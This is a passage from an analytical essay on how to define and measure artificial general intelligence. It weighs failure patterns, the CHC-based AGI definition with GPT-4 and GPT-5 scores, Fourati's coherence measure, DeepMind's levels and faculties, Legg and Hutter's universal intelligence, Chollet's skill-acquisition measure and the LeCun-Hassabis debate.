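where 15,504 is the number of ways to pick which 15 variants the model solves. The table gives the result for both explanations and for a third.

| Explanation | Success rate per variant | Chance of exactly 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.95 | 0.224% |
| Pattern matching | 0.60 | 7.46% |
| General but unreliable | 0.75 | 20.2% |

The result is about 33 times as likely under pattern matching as under general ability. The five failures outweigh the fifteen successes because each failure is eight times as likely at a success rate of 0.60 as at 0.95, while each success is only about 1.6 times as likely at 0.95 as at 0.60. A critic who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now be 97% confident that the model is matching patterns.

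The critic loses that confidence after considering a third explanation, that the model is general but unreliable. Such a model uses the right method on every variant but makes a slip, such as forgetting a wall, about one time in four. This explanation fits the result better than either of the others. If the critic had started by giving all three equal weight, pattern matching would now have a probability of about 27%, and unreliable general ability about 72%.

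A success rate of 0.75 fits best simply because 15 is three quarters of 20, so the fit doesn't mean that the model is general but unreliable. A pattern matcher with more varied training might also succeed three quarters of the time. The count makes a success rate of 0.95 unlikely, but it can't show why the model fails.

The tester can learn more by running each variant ten times. If the slips are random, the model should solve each variant about seven or eight times out of ten. If its success depends on how closely a variant resembles its training text, it might solve fifteen of the variants every time and the other five never. Either model would score about 150 out of 200, but one that slips at random a quarter of the time has only about a one in a million chance of failing a given variant all ten times, so repeated failure on the same five would rule out random slips.

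It still wouldn't prove that the model was pattern matching. Those five variants may have given the measurements in a diagram that the model couldn't read. In that case the five failures have one cause, and it was wrong to assume that the variants are independent. If the tester counts them as a single failure and keeps the fifteen successes, the original comparison reverses and favours general ability over pattern matching by about 123 to 1.

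Researchers therefore need to find out what the failed cases have in common. Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. A 2018 paper reported that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often had one. This explains far more than an error count would. Mitchell also mentions that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Random errors wouldn't depend on when a problem was published, so this suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the earlier ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same comparison would work on a new one.

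### People are uneven too

Defenders of current models often reply that people are uneven as well. Sutskever himself made a similar point when he told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", because each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. Even people with PhDs would not meet Hassabis's standard of PhD-level performance in every field.

This reply works well against the complaint that a system is weak in some subjects, but less obviously against the complaint that it fails at tasks closely related to ones it can do. A chemist who knows no Greek can still answer a chemistry question when a colleague rephrases it. But people sometimes fail when only the setting changes. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most choose wrongly. They do much better when the rule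 is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, although the logic is the same. If one such failure were enough to show that an ability isn't general, human reasoning wouldn't be general either.

Examples like this can't refute Sutskever, however, because he accepts that people make mistakes and says that models generalise much worse. To answer him, someone would have to find people who solve a set of problems about as often as the models do, give both groups the same variants of those problems, and show that their scores fall by a similar amount. If the people's scores fell by five points and the models' by twenty, pointing out that people are uneven too would do little to answer him.

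Sutskever expects a large difference because he finds human robustness "really staggering". He doesn't think evolution can fully explain it. Evolution may have prepared us to see and move, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which our distant ancestors didn't do. This weakens the comparison Chen and colleagues draw between evolution and pre-training, since evolution can't have given people the kind of programming knowledge a model gets from its training text. Evolution could have given people a better way of learning, which Sutskever thinks models lack.

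### Tasks that only look similar

Another reply is that critics judge how closely tasks are related by how similar people find them. Counting the letters in a word seems to people like a trivial part of reading, but a language model receives text in fragments that often contain several letters. The individual letters aren't laid out in its input, so the task is more like hearing a word and having to spell it.

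Tests designed for people, such as the bar exam, also rest on assumptions that may not hold for a model. Mitchell uses this point to question models' successes, but it applies to their failures too. A mistake that would reveal a serious gap in a person's understanding might have a much narrower cause in a model.

Defenders could use this reply to excuse any failure if they decide that two tasks were unrelated for the model only after it fails one of them. To avoid this, they would need to fix a measure of similarity before the test. For example, they might measure how much training on one task improves performance on the other, then show that this predicts which variants the model gets wrong.

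The reply also does little to explain failures when a tester changes only a name or the order of two sentences. Suppose a model can solve the paint problem when the decorator is called Oliver but not when she is called Priya. If a defender says that these are very different problems for the model, then its success must have depended on the name, or on something that went with the name in training, which is what critics mean when they say it hasn't generalised.

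### Failures that come from the interface

A model sometimes fails a test because of its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, according to an ARC Prize Foundation announcement that Marcus includes in his post. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model's reasoning for failures that mostly went away when the harness changed.

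Anyone using this as a defence would have to show that the new harness gives the model better access to the problem and doesn't solve part of it. Software that lets a model keep its own notes arguably just improves access, as glasses do for a student who can't read the board. Software with hints about the particular puzzles would be closer to solving part of the problem. One way to tell them apart is to use the same harness, unchanged, on tasks its designers never had in mind. If the model still does much better, the original interface was probably the problem.

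This defence works best for failures that involve images, tools or long sessions. It can't easily explain why a model answers one typed question correctly and gets a rewording of it wrong, because the harness is the same both times. A high score with a good harness also doesn't show how widely the model can use the ability. Marcus knew both of Astra's scores when he asked how robust it was, and he still expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

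## Definitions that compare AI with the range of human abilities

A critic who collects an AI system's failures still has to decide which ones matter and how much each should count. Several groups of researchers have tried to settle this in advance by listing human mental abilities, choosing tests for each, and comparing AI systems with people on each ability.

The best-known definition of this kind comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. His 32 co-authors include Marcus, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the theory of human intelligence that the definition is based on.

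### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

That theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, after three psychologists. It draws on more than a century of research in which psychologists gave people many tests and worked out which scores rise and fall together. If people who score well on remembering lists of words also tend to score well on remembering stories, for example, both tests probably draw on a shared memory ability. The theory sorts abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as long-term memory, and the top layer is a single general factor. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

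Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of what the system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in advanced high-school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document several pages long | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to multivariable calculus | 4 | 10 |
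| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story or phone number days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, and not make up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned round | 0 | 4 |
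| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says, and keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, and move a mouse pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Most points depend on a pass mark. In science, a system gets both points if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology. The shape patterns come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. A system takes the test twice, once with the patterns described in words and once with pictures. Each time, it gets no points if it does worse than the average person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

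To test long-term memory storage, the tester tells the system something and asks about it in a new session, often after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experience. In the same session, a model could look back at the earlier conversation in its input, which would be working memory. The tester also has to turn off external tools such as internet search.

The "well-educated adult" is a higher standard than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree wouldn't guarantee. Many graduates couldn't do the competition-level algebra required for full marks in mathematics, for example.

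### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of the maximum score. It lost all 10 points for long-term memory storage, more than in any other domain, and another 12 in the other two memory domains, so memory accounts for about half of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system that can't keep what it learns has to start again in every session. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of that gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

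GPT-5 lost 7 points on speed, its second-worst domain. It could read, write and do sums quickly, but it scored zero on tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. It seems odd that it lost more than twice as many points for slow reactions as the 3 it lost for reasoning, since a programmer who took a few seconds to notice a flashing light would be just as good at programming.

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model can't score higher there. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself would get the same 10 points as one that could do multivariable calculus. This cap makes sense for a definition based on an educated adult, but it means the AI proofs of autumn 2026 can raise a model's score only if they show abilities in other domains.

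The published scores are old, so it would be a mistake to treat 57% as an estimate for Astra. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also uses the 57% figure. In October 2025, the team thought a score of 100 within a year was unlikely. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, but different graders may reach different totals. The team also keeps its two sets of Raven's puzzles private.

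### Letting strengths make up for weaknesses

Because the ten scores are added together, high scores in some abilities can make up for low scores in others. A system with no long-term memory storage could still get 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the lack of memory storage to amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the formula as well. Suppose a system has scores s₁ to sₙ in n domains, each between 0 and 1. Their generalised mean is

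M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the exponent p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low scores count most heavily. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so mathematicians use the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. As p falls further, M(p) gets closer and closer to the system's lowest score.

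Fourati doesn't settle on one value of p. He averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

AUC = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the curve of M(p) plotted against p. The table compares three invented systems that have the same ordinary average.

| Ten domain scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
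| Five of 0.9, five of 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Nine of 0.667, one of 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The second system is weak in half of its domains but loses only 8 points out of 100 on Fourati's measure. The third is decent in nine domains and scores zero in one, and it loses 35 points. GPT-5 resembles the third system. Fourati gives it an ordinary average of 58% but an AUC of 24%. He gives GPT-4, which scored zero in four domains, an AUC of 7%.

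These results depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so he replaces every zero with 0.000001. That number is too small to affect the domain scores themselves, but it does affect the result. If he had used 0.001, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 31% instead of 16%, and its AUC about 29%, even though nobody could measure the difference between those two levels of memory.

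Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be 61%, only 3 points higher, but by his formula its AUC would rise from 24% to about 55%. Most of the gap between GPT-5's 58% average and its 24% AUC therefore comes from its score of zero on memory storage.

A system can score zero on this scale and still have some of the ability being tested. GPT-5 also got zero for visual reasoning, which is part of its visual score. To earn those points, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, so a model with 79% on all five would get nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%". The difference between zero and nearly zero has little effect on the ordinary average but a large effect on Fourati's measure.

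Splitting the domains more finely makes this worse. Fourati also calculates geometric means within each domain, and GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to almost nothing because it can't recognise rhythm or pitch. Many people's scores would also fall sharply. Someone who hears and speaks perfectly but can't judge a tune would get 90% for auditory processing on the original scoring, but 25% on a geometric mean with the same weights and the same replacement for zero.

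Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so a very weak one holds back the rest. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, and those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no measurable long-term memory storage, which suggests that its abilities don't depend on one another the way people's do. Fourati's argument is stronger for a job that lasts for weeks, where the missing memory would matter more.

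He also compares his results with other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's AUC of 24% than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4's AUC of 7% is close to its 6% on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These matches are weak support for using the AUC, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions. With an easier set of puzzles, the ordinary average would have been the closer match.

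Under both measures, a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks in all ten domains. Even under the original definition, then, a system with a serious weakness in one domain can't qualify as AGI by scoring well in others. The two measures give different estimates of how far a system is from AGI if it falls short, so a score of 57% doesn't show that AGI is more than half finished.

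Fourati's formula measures how balanced a system's scores are across domains, though he calls this "coherence". Ten domain scores can't show whether a system contradicts itself when someone rewords a question. Hendrycks and colleagues tell testers to try rephrased questions, mainly to catch models that have trained on the test, but the total score doesn't show how much a model's answers changed.

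### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI*, a position paper from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), had already proposed a scheme that rates performance and generality separately and avoids adding up scores. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The next level, first called "Virtuoso" and now "Exceptional", requires the 99th percentile, and a "Superhuman" system does better than everyone. The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

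Each of these ratings can apply to a narrow AI or a general one. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the framework classes current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI, but Morris and colleagues gave the Competent rating only for the tasks the chatbots did best.

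These ratings are out of date, since mathematics, once a weakness, is now perhaps the greatest strength of the best models. The framework is still useful for comparing definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI at the Emerging level and the one in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level.

Each level requires a given performance on "most" tasks, so an uneven system can reach it despite failing at a few, while excelling at only a few isn't enough. The rating therefore depends on how the tasks are counted. If a list has fifty kinds of writing and three kinds of remembering, a lack of long-term memory will barely affect a system's rating, but a different list could rule the system out. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that clear ratings would need a standard set of tasks. They also make the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality,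 which would probably exclude a system without long-term memory whatever tasks were on the list.

Their scheme also has only two classes of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses several levels, including one for agents that can work across most human cognitive domains. The extra levels help classify systems that work in more than one domain but don't yet cover most of them.

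### A profile instead of a total

In March 2026 DeepMind published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

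Testing has three stages. First, the system takes a wide range of tests for each faculty, using questions that its developers have kept out of training and that an independent party has checked. Next, a large sample of adults takes the same tests under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The adults should represent the population, except that all must have finished upper secondary school. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty, and publish the ten percentages without combining them.

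Under this plan, strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. A system that beats the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

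Few adults would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one adult in a thousand would do so. They are related, so the true figure must be higher, but even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be only one in eleven. A system that beat the median on all ten would therefore be more evenly able than nearly all of the people whose intelligence it is compared with. Calling a system less general than a human because it falls below the median on one faculty therefore seems too strict. A score well below what almost any adult gets would be better evidence.

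Nobody could draw such a profile for a real system when the plan came out, and the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition on the data-science website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

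### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists have spent decades checking this for people. For example, scores on Raven's patterns predict how well a person will do on many other tests, so psychologists treat a good score as a sign of general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI, so they give on-the-spot reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability.

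That concession affects the ten domains as well as the weights, because the domains come from patterns in people's scores, and a model's abilities may group differently. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory when the material was text, one point out of four when it was visual, and none when it was sound. Its scores may depend more on the kind of input than on a single working memory ability. Factor analysis of many models' scores could show which abilities group together.

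Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind drew up a different list from the same science of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues give three of their ten domains to memory and one to speed. Burnell and colleagues have one faculty for memory and don't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also don't divide memory into short-term and long-term systems, since those are mechanisms of the human brain that an AI may not share.

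The total depends heavily on how the domains are grouped. If GPT-5's three memory domains counted as one, with the other seven unchanged, its score would rise from 57% to about 65%. Removing the speed domain as well would raise it to about 70%. Neither grouping is obviously wrong for a machine.

Some tests also measure something different when a machine takes them. Someone who lists uses for a pencil has to search their memory within a time limit, but a language model produces words so fast that a long list may be poor evidence of how it finds ideas. Visual processing includes making short videos, which people can't do without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a model's pictures and videos aren't directly equivalent to human imagination, but include them as a rough measure of the ability to turn ideas into images.

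Tools raise a similar problem. If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures search rather than memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search, and feeding a model huge amounts of text at once, as "capability contortions" that use a strength to hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on its harness, and they want the human participants to have the same tools. A model that keeps good notes between sessions might therefore do well on memory under DeepMind's plan, while Hendrycks and colleagues could argue that it still had no long-term storage.

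The results are still useful, but these problems limit what they can support. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks, and that these tests can't replace trying a system in the job it will do. Until they do, a high score on Raven's patterns is good evidence that a model can solve such patterns and much weaker evidence that it can reason about anything else. GPT-5's failure on memory storage is easier to interpret because the tasks are useful in themselves. An assistant that forgets by Thursday what a client asked for on Monday is less useful, whether or not "long-term memory storage" is the right name for what it lacks.

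## Definitions based on learning, and the objection that nothing is general

A list of human abilities can't show how well a machine would cope with something not on the list. Some researchers have therefore tried to define intelligence by how well an agent does in situations it has to learn about for itself. Nobody can use their definitions to grade a real system directly, but the mathematics clarifies what a general ability would be and how much a failure on an easy task should count against it. Other researchers reply that no intelligence, including human intelligence, is general.

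### Every environment a computer could run

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues later used against AGI's supporters, and turns each part of it into mathematics. The environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player who keeps seeing two heads will switch to guessing two. The agent isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the rewards, as a dog does in training.

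The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
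- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more because they think intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

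The measure ranks simple programs sensibly. Legg and Hutter show that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Looking ahead also raises an agent's score. In one of their environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for the same two turns, but an agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

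### What a failure costs

If an agent earns nothing in an environment where it could have earned the full reward of 1, its score is lower by an amount that depends only on the environment's complexity.

| Complexity in bits | Weight | Failures that cost as much as one at complexity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 128 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 131,072 |

An agent that fails in one environment of complexity 3 therefore loses as much as one that fails in 128 environments of complexity 10. Success in a few complicated environments can't make up for failure in a very simple one, which seems to support Hassabis's view that elementary mistakes count heavily against a system that can win olympiad medals.

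But "simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment, not that people would find it easy. An unfamiliar kitchen is a very complex environment, though most adults could make coffee in it. A few lines of code can multiply two enormous prime numbers and reward the agent for recovering them from the product, which nobody could do by hand. Failing at this would lower an agent's score as much as failing at any other environment with an equally short description. Legg and Hutter recognise that complexity differs from difficulty, and give the example of a very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They use complexity because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) records the criticism that this puts very high weight on the simplest problems and is used in place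 of an actual measure of difficulty.

The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages can add at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, because a program in the new language can begin with a translator for the old one. But if the switch adds ten bits to one environment and none to another, the first loses 99.9% of its weight relative to the second. Legg and Hutter accept that a different language could change which of two agents scores higher. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the language is simple, but admit that they have no elegant solution. The figure of 128 is therefore exact for a given language, but the choice of language partly determines which environments have complexity 3.

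### Why nobody can calculate the score

To find an environment's complexity, a tester would have to show that no program shorter than the one they have found describes it. They can't do this by running all the shorter programs, because some never stop and no general procedure can identify which ones. This is the halting problem, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives as the reason that universal intelligence can't be computed. A tester who finds a 500-bit description knows that the complexity is at most 500, but can't be sure that there isn't a 300-bit one.

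Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They suggest that a tester could generate random programs as environments, try the agent in each one and weight the results by the length of the program. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests replacing complexity with a "speed prior", which gives more weight to environments that a computer can run quickly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and also tries to make the idea usable. Such changes make testing possible, but they also alter the weights, and so how much each failure lowers an agent's score.

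Nobody knows how a person would score on the universal intelligence measure. Legg and Hutter think people would do well in extremely simple environments, but point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it doesn't matter how an agent gets its rewards. A look-up table like Maudlin's would count as highly intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this confuses intelligence with skill, since developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice.

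He describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered with the right action for each, then handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would fail in a situation unlike those it had stored. OpenAI Five, which could play only 16 of the more than 100 characters in the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat some of the world's top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

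Like Maudlin, Chollet thinks skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game, and probably could have learned something else instead. Chollet thinks that in a machine, only skill at learning a broad range of new tasks would show intelligence.

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation.

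| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that its designer could work out completely in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |
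| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A human being |

In 2019 François Chollet thought even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached the broad level of generalisation. He also separates what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. If the developers know which puzzles a test contains, they can solve the puzzles themselves and build the method into the system. The developers have then done most of the generalising, even though the system may never have seen the test.

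Chollet's definition of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task, the calculation is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He multiplies this by the value of the task, then averages over the possible courses of training and all the tasks in a chosen scope. Like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either. He defines the three other quantities using the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share of that program's information that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, and it is greater for a slow learner that needs to see the same thing many times. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program's information that would still be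 missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that handles every training case.

Three invented learners reach the same level of skill at one task, which counts as 1:

| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Well prepared | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

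The well-prepared learner needs the least practice but gets the lowest score, because it already had most of the answer when it started. By this measure, a model that solves a hard problem after training on thousands of similar ones has shown skill but little intelligence. Failure on an easy problem isn't decisive either, because Chollet would want to know how much relevant training the system had received.

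Legg and Hutter's definition also favours fast learning, since an agent that takes a long time to work out an environment misses rewards in the meantime. Unlike Chollet's, it doesn't penalise an agent for what it knew at the start. It also leaves out computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. How a model learned to draft contracts doesn't matter to somebody who needs one drafted. Chollet's definition is more useful to somebody who wants to know whether the model could learn a job that its developers never thought of, since that person does need to consider how it learned.

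*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that so broad a concept can be reduced to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would guide research, and doesn't claim that his is the only correct one. He designed the ARC tests as a practical approximation.

### Everything up to a level of difficulty

Both of these definitions combine how general an agent is with how capable it is. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure the two separately. A tester sorts tasks by difficulty and plots the share that the agent solves at each level. The area under this curve measures the agent's capability, while the shape shows how general the agent is. A fully general agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing harder, even if that limit is very low.

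The calculation uses a quantity called spread. If C is the capability and M is the area under the curve after multiplying its height at each point by the difficulty there, then

spread = √(2M − C²)

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. The table shows four invented agents on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 2, nothing harder | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
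| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Nothing below 5, everything above it | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The first agent is weak but completely general, like an assistant that can do any simple errand. The fourth has the same capability as the second but the lowest generality possible for that capability, like an extreme version of the model that proves theorems but can't count. This measure reflects uneven performance better than Legg and Hutter's does, because it compares an agent's failures with the difficulty of the tasks it can do.

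The result depends on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to measure it by features of the task itself, such as the number of items an animal has to remember. For puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, they used a measure that combines the length of a program with its running time. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some hard series, but they were less general than most people because they missed easy series with a different kind of pattern. If difficulty is instead based on how many people solve each task, a machine's performance may look uneven only because different tasks are hard for it than for people.

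### Hassabis and LeCun

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at New York University, objects to calling even human intelligence general. On 22 December 2025 Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the human brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Elon Musk posted the same day that Hassabis was right.

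LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller answer in a February 2026 position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that we mistake this for generality because we can't see our own blind spots. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but machines mastered chess long before they could walk well. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Bats and other animals also do things that people can't, such as navigating by echoes.

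Chollet had already given a better example. People are very good at finding a short route that visits every dot on a page, at least when there are few dots. If one word of the instruction changes, so that they must find the longest route through the same dots instead of the shortest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. If an AI system failed like this, critics would probably cite it as proof that the system doesn't generalise.

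Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but say it wouldn't matter if it were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's argument does seem too weak for his purpose. A cheap laptop could also run any program with unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent.

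The reply about the tiny fraction is weak too, because most possible problems contain nothing to learn. Suppose someone assigns a random yes or no to each of the million or so patterns of 20 switches. A learner could memorise the answers but could never work out a new one from those it had seen. Nearly all possible assignments of answers are like this, so every learner fails at nearly all of them. The examples of chess and the longest route are more persuasive because other systems find something there that people miss.

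Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense but keeps using the term, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction. But a general hospital is still general although it provides only medical care, and Hassabis had said explicitly that he didn't mean universal.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts the same. A similar result holds for methods of learning.

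For example, an agent might see the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and have to predict the last. There are 16 possible strings, and each opening, such as 000, belongs to two of them, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Any rule the agent uses, whether it continues the pattern or breaks it, will be right about one string in each pair, or 8 out of 16.

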